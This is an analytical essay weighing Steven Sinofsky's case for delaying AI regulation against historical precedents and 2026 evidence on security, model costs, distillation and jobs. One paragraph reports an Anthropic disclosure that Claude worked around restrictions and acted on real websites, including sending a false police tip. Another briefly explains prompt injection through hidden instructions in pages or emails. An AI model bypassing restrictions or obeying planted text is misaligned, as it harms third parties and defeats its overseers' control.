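The June order makes the encryption comparison unusually apt, since the government again used export law to control software. The government's handling of the matter also supports some of Sinofsky's distrust. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, says the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models, and thinks power is steadily consolidating even though officials often partly reverse individual decisions. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, warns that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning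 about hard choices. But the June order lasted weeks, while the encryption rules lasted decades. Brad Smith of Microsoft, who complained about the lack of clear rules, told Fortune that Washington was right to act on Fable but had used the wrong tool.

### Trustworthy Computing and the cost of waiting

Bill Gates announced Trustworthy Computing, Microsoft's security program, in January 2002. In post 211, Sinofsky emphasizes that the PC was twenty years old by then and Microsoft knew from experience what went wrong with it. He recalls colleagues joking about what would have happened if they had tried the same thing in 1990, by forcing every program to accept security updates. Most PCs then had no connection for receiving updates, and patching was "a hit-or-miss activity at best". He thought AI in 2023 was about as mature as the PC in 1990, and that ordering it to be trustworthy would be like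 ordering software to be free of bugs.

Sinofsky is persuasive about 1990, but security had become a serious problem by the early 2000s. In post 215 he describes how Windows XP, released in August 2001, soon suffered a series of security incidents, and how Microsoft needed a 36-month, all-hands project to secure it. Security flaws also disrupted Microsoft's customers. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, recalls that during the SQL Slammer worm of January 2003, the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week to patch its systems. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it.

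Missing technology can't explain all of the delay. Windows XP shipped with a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted connections, but Microsoft left it switched off until August 2004, when it turned it on for everyone at the end of the repair project. Post 215 itself says that "a system is only secure if it is secure by default". Microsoft could have followed that rule in 2001, and a modest legal requirement might have made it do so. Customers had little chance of winning damages afterwards because software licenses disclaim nearly all liability, which weakens Sinofsky's claim that existing law is enough.

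Still, PC users could recover from the years of worms and lost work that resulted from waiting to regulate. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who spent his career studying disasters in complex systems, concluded in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2008) that no software failure had yet had catastrophic consequences for society. Whether waiting was worth it depends on what early rules would have done to the industry, which nobody can measure.

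### Nuclear power and the Digital Markets Act

Sinofsky cites nuclear energy as a warning about letting officials choose how people may use a technology. In post 211, he says the country is full of warheads but has few nuclear power plants because the government decided it should be that way.

The United States has more than 90 power reactors, the most of any country, and they supply nearly a fifth of its electricity. Washington also promoted nuclear power by opening the field to private companies in 1954 and capping their liability for accidents in 1957. Regulation did later make plants slower and more expensive to build, but so did poor project management, and cheap natural gas took away many of the customers. A larger problem is that comparing AI to nuclear physics weakens the case for leaving AI alone, because hardly anyone thinks the government should have left nuclear weapons to the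 market. Even a16z's *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment* observes that people take government control of them so much for granted that it sounds strange to mention.

Sinofsky's example of life under detailed rules is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which made Apple allow other companies' app stores on the iPhone. In post 215 he makes an engineering argument that the makers of Windows and Android chose openness, low prices and wide choice and got viruses and unreliable software as well, while Apple chose tight control and got safety, privacy and battery life. Customers could buy either. He compares the regulators to an executive who is shown two options with real drawbacks and demands an "Option 3" with the advantages of both.

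Sinofsky had dealt with EU regulation himself at Microsoft. The EU once made the company offer a version of Windows without its media player, even though other companies' programs relied on the playback software that came with the player. PC makers ordered almost no copies. Apple's customers have lost out too. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back several new features in Europe, including its AI tools, and blamed the Digital Markets Act.

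The example is weaker as evidence about AI. Sinofsky presents the act as precautionary, but the iPhone was sixteen years old when the rules took effect, and European regulators had spent much of that time on cases against large platforms. He thinks they never showed harm to consumers, but that is a dispute about whether a known problem was serious and has little to do with regulating an invention too early. His praise for the iPhone also fits poorly with his case for waiting. Apple restricted the phone's software from the start, before the phone had any problems of its own, because of what had gone wrong on PCs. He would say that a company, unlike a regulator, can lose customers if it makes the wrong choice for its own product.

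### Betteridge's reply and the missing failures

Ian Betteridge answered post 211 by denying that innovation normally goes unregulated. Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I* quotes him at length. He says that nobody will get a permit to run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, and that experimental chemistry in a garage is against the law. He accepts that such rules stifle innovation but considers them "entirely justified". He argues that technology executives should expect the same treatment for AI, since they describe it as world-changing.

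Sinofsky's best answer would be that these rules cover dangerous materials and places. A physicist can publish a reactor design without a license, and most software research has never needed one. Anyone who uses a model to make a weapon is already breaking the law. This argument works well for ordinary programs but less well for a model that could give someone most of the help needed to make a weapon, because releasing such a model is closer to handing out the dangerous material than to publishing a theory.

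The precedents Sinofsky picks (microprocessors, databases, spreadsheets and the internet) are also all successes, so they can't show how often alarmed people are right. Leaded gasoline and asbestos had early critics too, and governments let companies sell both for decades, with terrible results. No list of precedents could include a technology that caused human extinction, because no one would have survived to cite it.

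Sinofsky could reply that computing, not toxic chemicals, is the right comparison for AI, because programmers can change software after release. He could add that the bias runs both ways, since the list also omits products that regulation prevented. One example, from post 211, is the use of face recognition in homes and shops, which he thinks official disapproval held back. Both replies have some force, but the second shows only that history is a poor guide in either direction, while his argument depends on history being a good guide.

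Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative and still "normal", and reject the view that it is something like a separate species. Electricity is regulated through wiring codes, inspections and oversight of utilities.

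### Computer security in 2026

Sinofsky discusses security, a field he knows well, in post 242, *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, published on August 30, 2026. In the summary, he says that AI makes security problems faster and bigger without altering their "fundamental nature". The title suggests that he thinks people frighten themselves by treating software as a creature with intentions.

Some security specialists agree with him. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, notes that attacks have spread by themselves since a Cornell student released one in 1988. It argues that known defenses that don't use AI stop even the fastest attacks. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) adds a reason to doubt limits on models. Finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to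 attack, so nobody can build a model that does only one. If companies make their own models report suspicious users, attackers can run open models instead, so the measure might gain "a few months at best".

A year earlier, the same site had made a more dramatic prediction. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) said that AI agents able to hack on their own would "change everything", citing a government contest in which seven teams' systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing. In October 2026, newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, led to a surge of break-ins. *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* (Häggström, 2026) traces them to the hacking ability of frontier models and calls those days probably the worst ever for computer security.

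The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a position closer to Sinofsky's. On November 24, it described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The agency, which has no stake in the American debate, was making almost exactly the same claim as post 242.

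The rules may still need to change. Defenders keep up only while they fix flaws at least as fast as attackers find them. If AI triples the rate of discovery and companies patch no faster, the number of open flaws keeps growing, even if they are all of familiar types. Much of safety law is about scale, which is why trucks and bicycles have different licensing rules even though they obey the same physics.

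Anthropic's own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), is harder to fit into post 242. The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, which Fortune also covered, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

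*Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (Martin, 2026), written a month before this disclosure, separates two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is what criminals will do with AI, which the British agency studied. The second is who is responsible for the actions of AI agents. Ciaran Martin, the agency's first head, wants the AI companies to propose a workable system of legal accountability. Post 242's summary answers only the question about criminals.

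Sinofsky could also cite the 1988 worm as a case where existing law coped with runaway software. It spread much further than its author, Robert Morris, intended, and an appeals court still upheld his conviction, ruling that he had to intend only the unauthorized access and not the damage. Morris did, however, mean his program to enter other people's computers. Criminal hacking law requires a person who intended the access, and there may be none when a model gets around a restriction on its own. A victim could still sue for negligence, but only if the company discloses what happened.

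Prompt injection raises a similar difficulty. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text may follow them. In *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues*, hiblick (2026) calls this an entirely new class of software weakness, then compares it to the way con artists have always talked people into things. So even this new problem has a precedent, though the remedy for the older one was to train employees.

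### The premise of no products

Post 211 ends with the claim most important to its case for waiting: "We simply have no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". This was doubtful even in 2023. Pixel Envy's *Managing ‘A.I.’ Risks* replied that companies such as OpenAI were already selling access to biased models, and Sinofsky had mentioned "AI products just in market less than a year" one paragraph earlier. He probably meant that no product had been on sale long enough to have a track record, which would be a fair point.

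By December 2026 that reading has failed as well. AI products have been on sale for four years, and their problems include documented break-ins and a false police tip. Sinofsky's standard is that governments should regulate problems they know about. That now supports rules about these problems, such as a duty to report when an agent acts on someone else's system, but not rules against harms that remain hypothetical, such as an AI-assisted epidemic.

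In the July 2026 podcast, which a16z titled *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, he still wanted governments to wait, but now his reason was that they don't fully understand the technology. That is a different condition, and it may never be met. Nobody fully understood the PC in 2002, when Microsoft began to secure it. Waiting also has a drawback that his own theory of regulatory capture predicts. Pixel Envy argues that as an industry grows, rules get harder to write and increasingly favor any company that can afford to shape them.

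In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept much of Sinofsky's worry about acting too soon, but conclude that the government should avoid overregulating for now while building its ability to regulate competently later, if the need becomes clear. The federal government had little of that ability when it was needed. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that federal assessment of advanced models went from "non-existent" to an established process in a chaotic six or eight weeks, after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do.

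## AI as the next computing platform: the forecasts and the results

Sinofsky's case for waiting also depends on his forecast that AI will develop as earlier computing platforms did, getting cheaper, spreading to many suppliers and becoming an ordinary part of work. If he is right, existing law and competition can probably handle AI as they handled the PC. But if AI is a different kind of technology, or moves much faster, the PC is a poor guide to how long governments can wait.

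He was less sure in 2023. In post 211 he wrote that he was "by no means certain" AI was the next platform, and that it might be an ingredient companies would add to existing products. In post 208, Hardcore Software's *Ultimate Guide to Platforms*, he defined a platform as an ingredient in other people's success that is important enough to hold a market position of its own. AI models now fit that definition, since many software companies build their products on them. But he also warned that a platform can be used everywhere and still earn little, as Adobe's PDF did once it became an open standard.

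### A new layer of tools

By May 2025 he no longer had that doubt. In *From Typewriters to Transformers* (post 232), he calls AI the next "abstraction layer", a tool that hides the details of the work beneath it. When he started college in 1983, the faculty worried that students who drafted on word processors would never learn to write. They planned to compare a few of these students with the rest, but the Macintosh arrived in January 1984 and made the experiment pointless. He was also in one of the first groups of computer science majors who could skip physics and electrical engineering. Critics said these students would never understand computers, and he says the critics were wrong.

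A reader objected in the comments that earlier tools automated manual work, while AI may automate the thinking. Another replied that a typewriter is reliable. Earlier tools are also easier to inspect. When a word processor hyphenates a word wrongly, someone can look up the rules a programmer wrote. A language model's rules come from training, and even its makers can't read most of them.

Sinofsky anticipates the objection that some tools can do harm. He answers that the future "doesn't just wait around for everyone to come to a consensus". That may be true, but it supports preparing early as much as holding off.

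Nine days later, in post 233, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Sinofsky (2025) praised an Apple paper of the same name as "fantastic" and concluded that "AI is not human". The Apple researchers had tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed on the hard ones. The abstract describes this failure as a "complete accuracy collapse" (quoted in Willison, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*). The reasoning models also wrote less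 working as they neared that point, though they had room for more.

Critics said the test itself caused some of the failures. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that long lists of moves ran into the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models did much better when asked for a program that would print the moves. Willison compared the puzzles to the many trick questions that expose failings in language models. These replies don't explain why one model solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed a river crossing that takes 11 moves.

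The paper is now weak evidence of a lasting ceiling, though. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sinofsky's own lesson still holds, since a machine can prove a theorem without being human. But the lesson has little bearing on whether AI needs rules, because a machine can also break into a computer without being human.

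### Speed and measurement

In post 211, Sinofsky wrote that AI was not advancing at the exponential rates of microprocessors, data storage or the early web. In the next paragraph, he said that nobody had a reliable measure of AI's capabilities, "let alone the velocity". Without a way to measure the speed of AI's progress, he had no basis for saying it was advancing more slowly than those technologies had.

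The evidence now contradicts the claim about speed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That means the cost halves roughly every three and a quarter months, while transistor counts double every two years under Moore's Law. Price and transistor counts are different measures, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. The claim was already doubtful in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

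Sinofsky's argument about measurement was stronger, and it still partly holds. The Epoch Capabilities Index now combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index shows a trend, but a point on it has no natural meaning, and the underlying benchmarks become less useful over time. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark, had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct answers.

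METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Leading companies also disagree about how to measure AI capability. OpenAI proposed tying limits on AI to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

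The claim that no reliable measure existed was fair in 2023 but only partly true by 2026. It supports Sinofsky's argument against fixed thresholds, but it also supports the kind of reporting duty he opposed, because the companies hold some of the best evidence.

### DeepSeek and scaling out

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower reported cost. About a week later, Sinofsky published *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)* as post 228 of Hardcore Software. Pirate Wires, an online technology publication, reprinted it with light edits as *DeepSeek Was Inevitable*.

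Sinofsky argues in the essay that computing repeats a cycle. After an innovation, rich companies "scale up" by building ever larger central systems, until someone "scales out" with many smaller, cheaper ones. Mainframes gave way to minicomputers, then to PCs and phones. His main example is AT&T, which told Microsoft in the 1990s that internet technology was a toy because it lacked features such as guaranteed quality of service. AT&T wanted to build the "information superhighway" by enlarging its phone network. Cisco, which had been selling networking equipment to universities, supplied the internet's infrastructure instead, with far less capital. He thinks Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were repeating AT&T's mistake, and that someone outside those companies was bound to find a cheaper way.

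He admits that "this is all confirmation bias for me". The AT&T story also omits that early internet traffic ran largely over lines leased from phone companies, so the cheap newcomers depended on the incumbents' expensive network. DeepSeek may have depended on an incumbent too. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

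Some of the essay's forecasts have held up better than others. Sinofsky was right that core technologies would become commodities, at least for any given level of ability. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. American companies also treat models as interchangeable. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the firms adopting Chinese open-weight models. The chairs say the firms use these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and effective. The chairs had no reason to exaggerate these strengths, since they want to bar such models from federal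 contract work.

The prediction that scaling out would replace scaling up looks wrong so far. In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion in capital spending for the year and Alphabet at least $175 billion. DeepSeek's successors are also getting bigger. The Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Information called it the largest open-source model in the world. It topped a leading coding leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, found it slow and judged that its performance generally came at the expense of speed and cost. A preliminary estimate of its Epoch index score put it exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

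Sinofsky also expected companies that neither bundled AI with other products nor gave it away to be "caught in the middle". OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious examples, and in November 2026 they had the most capable models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch index, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

His claim that the market won't accept "consumption-based pricing", in which customers pay for what they use, has also done badly. Semafor says demand for tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill, "exploded" once agents became useful. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole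 team a year or two. A buyer who compares that bill with the cost of a team has little reason to object to paying by use.

It is too early to judge whether the sellers can sustain their businesses at such prices. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. That revenue includes flat subscriptions, so it can't settle the question about metering either. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom Willison (2026) quotes, says companies recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink. On his account, the newest models earn a premium while the models behind them become the commodity Sinofsky described.

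That mixture makes regulation harder than it would be if either approach had clearly won. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so a rule that binds only the few companies at the frontier gains a limited amount of time.

### Distillation

Distillation is one reason the gap stays short. In its original form, a small model learns to copy the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models usually hide most of those probabilities, so rivals train on the models' written answers instead. Toner (2026) told the Senate about Anthropic's report that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts to collect answers in more than 16 million exchanges.

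The White House responded on April 23, 2026, with a memorandum by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. In it, Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of such distillation, according to Fudan University. Anthropic then told lawmakers that operators tied to Alibaba had run 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, Lawfare reports. On July 22, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

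Sinofsky published post 241, *Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*, the next day. In his summary, he calls recent attempts at government intervention "short-sighted" and technically weak. His firm made a related case that week. In the podcast *Ben Horowitz*, posted on July 26, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed distillation and the push to restrict open models. Horowitz considers these models critical for security and competition.

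Others agree with him on the technical point. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it will taint a core technique that researchers and businesses use every day. Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of open models, according to IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, which LawAI also carries, argues that "theft" is the wrong word because a distiller never sees the model's weights or code and copyright doesn't protect what it learns. Thezvi considers distillation clearly part of the story behind Kimi K3 but "nothing close to the whole story", and SiliconANGLE (2026) found researchers who doubted that it explained the model's abilities.

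The argument for acting on distillation doesn't require banning it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* warns that large-scale copying weakens the incentive to pay for frontier research and complicates export controls on chips, because a rival can obtain some of the results without the hardware. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that researchers affiliated with China's military are working on ways to distill models without detection. American Action Forum reports that the Treasury Secretary has suggested sanctions on foreign companies that distill unlawfully. The group wants policymakers to judge distillation by how companies use it rather than restrict it broadly.

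A company that opens thousands of fake accounts is breaking its contract and perhaps the law, which fits Sinofsky's view that existing rules are enough. But those rules are harder to enforce against a firm in Beijing. Blocking the traffic may not work either. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes a network of about five million hijacked internet addresses that was scraping a software archive, probably for training data. Across that many addresses, MiniMax's share of the exchanges, over 13 million, would average fewer than three per address. The blog concludes that AI companies must either build better defenses or raise prices until copying is unprofitable.

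Sinofsky is right that restricting distillation in general would be a mistake. It is too early to judge whether narrower measures against fraud will work. The dispute also complicates his account of DeepSeek, because the cheap models he admires may depend on someone continuing to build expensive ones.

### The death of software, and the jobs

Early in 2026 investors decided that AI would let companies do without much of the software they buy. Evans explains in *AI, tools and transformation* that the idea is attractive because someone who once needed an engineer to automate a dull task can ask a model to build the tool in five minutes, or just to do the task. Sinofsky (2026) dismissed the investors' view as "Nonsense" in *Death of Software. Nah*.

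Sinofsky says that in three earlier transitions, the people who predicted a whole new world were wildly optimistic about how soon it would come. People expected the PC to eliminate the data center, but data centers grew enormously and filled with PC hardware. In the 1990s technologists thought Amazon would put Walmart out of business, and a few years later investors mocked Amazon as "Amazon Dot Bomb"; both companies are now trillion-dollar retailers. In media, Netflix went from mailing DVDs to producing its own shows, and there is far more to watch and read than 25 years ago.

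The media case is less encouraging for newspaper staff, since an industry can produce more than ever while many of its workers lose their livelihoods. Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newsroom jobs at American newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020.

He then makes five predictions, which had had ten months to come true by December:

| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
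| There will be more software than ever | Small teams with AI agents write and rewrite very large programs in weeks or months | Borne out so far |
| AI will become part of how banks, shops and other businesses work, and they will grow larger and more complex | Adoption is wide, but restructuring an industry takes years | Too early to judge |
| New tools will do things that software doesn't do yet | Personal agents browse, send email and make purchases for their users | Borne out so far |
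| Expertise in each field will matter more | Alpöge steered the Riemann proof until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced" him | Too early to judge |
| Some companies will fail, but not broadly on any investor's timeline | Ten months is too short a test | Too early to judge |

To support the prediction about expertise, Sinofsky says that more people work in more banking locations per capita than ever before. In the United States the number of bank branches peaked around 2009 and has since fallen by roughly a fifth, while the population has grown.

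His broader claim about work goes back to post 211, where he wrote that technology had so far been "a creator of jobs, not a destroyer of them". He recalled that people had expected the PC to put typists and bookkeepers out of work, but that word processors and spreadsheets then greatly increased the number of people doing those tasks. He saw no basis for assuming that marketing and law would be different.

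Studies from 2026 find no collapse in total employment, but several find worse outcomes for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that AI does not explain all of the decline in youth hiring.

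White-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause.

It is too early to judge Sinofsky's long-run claim, because the jobs that the PC created took years to appear. But the early evidence on new graduates leans against him, and a story in his February essay may explain why. Bankers in the 1980s expected a few college kids to run the spreadsheets while they made the deals, but by 1995 every banker had to build their own models. If AI lets experienced people absorb junior work in the same way, firms will need fewer juniors. In post 211, Sinofsky conceded that such disruption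 is "enormously difficult on specific individuals" and trusted employers to retrain them, but that wouldn't help graduates who were never hired.
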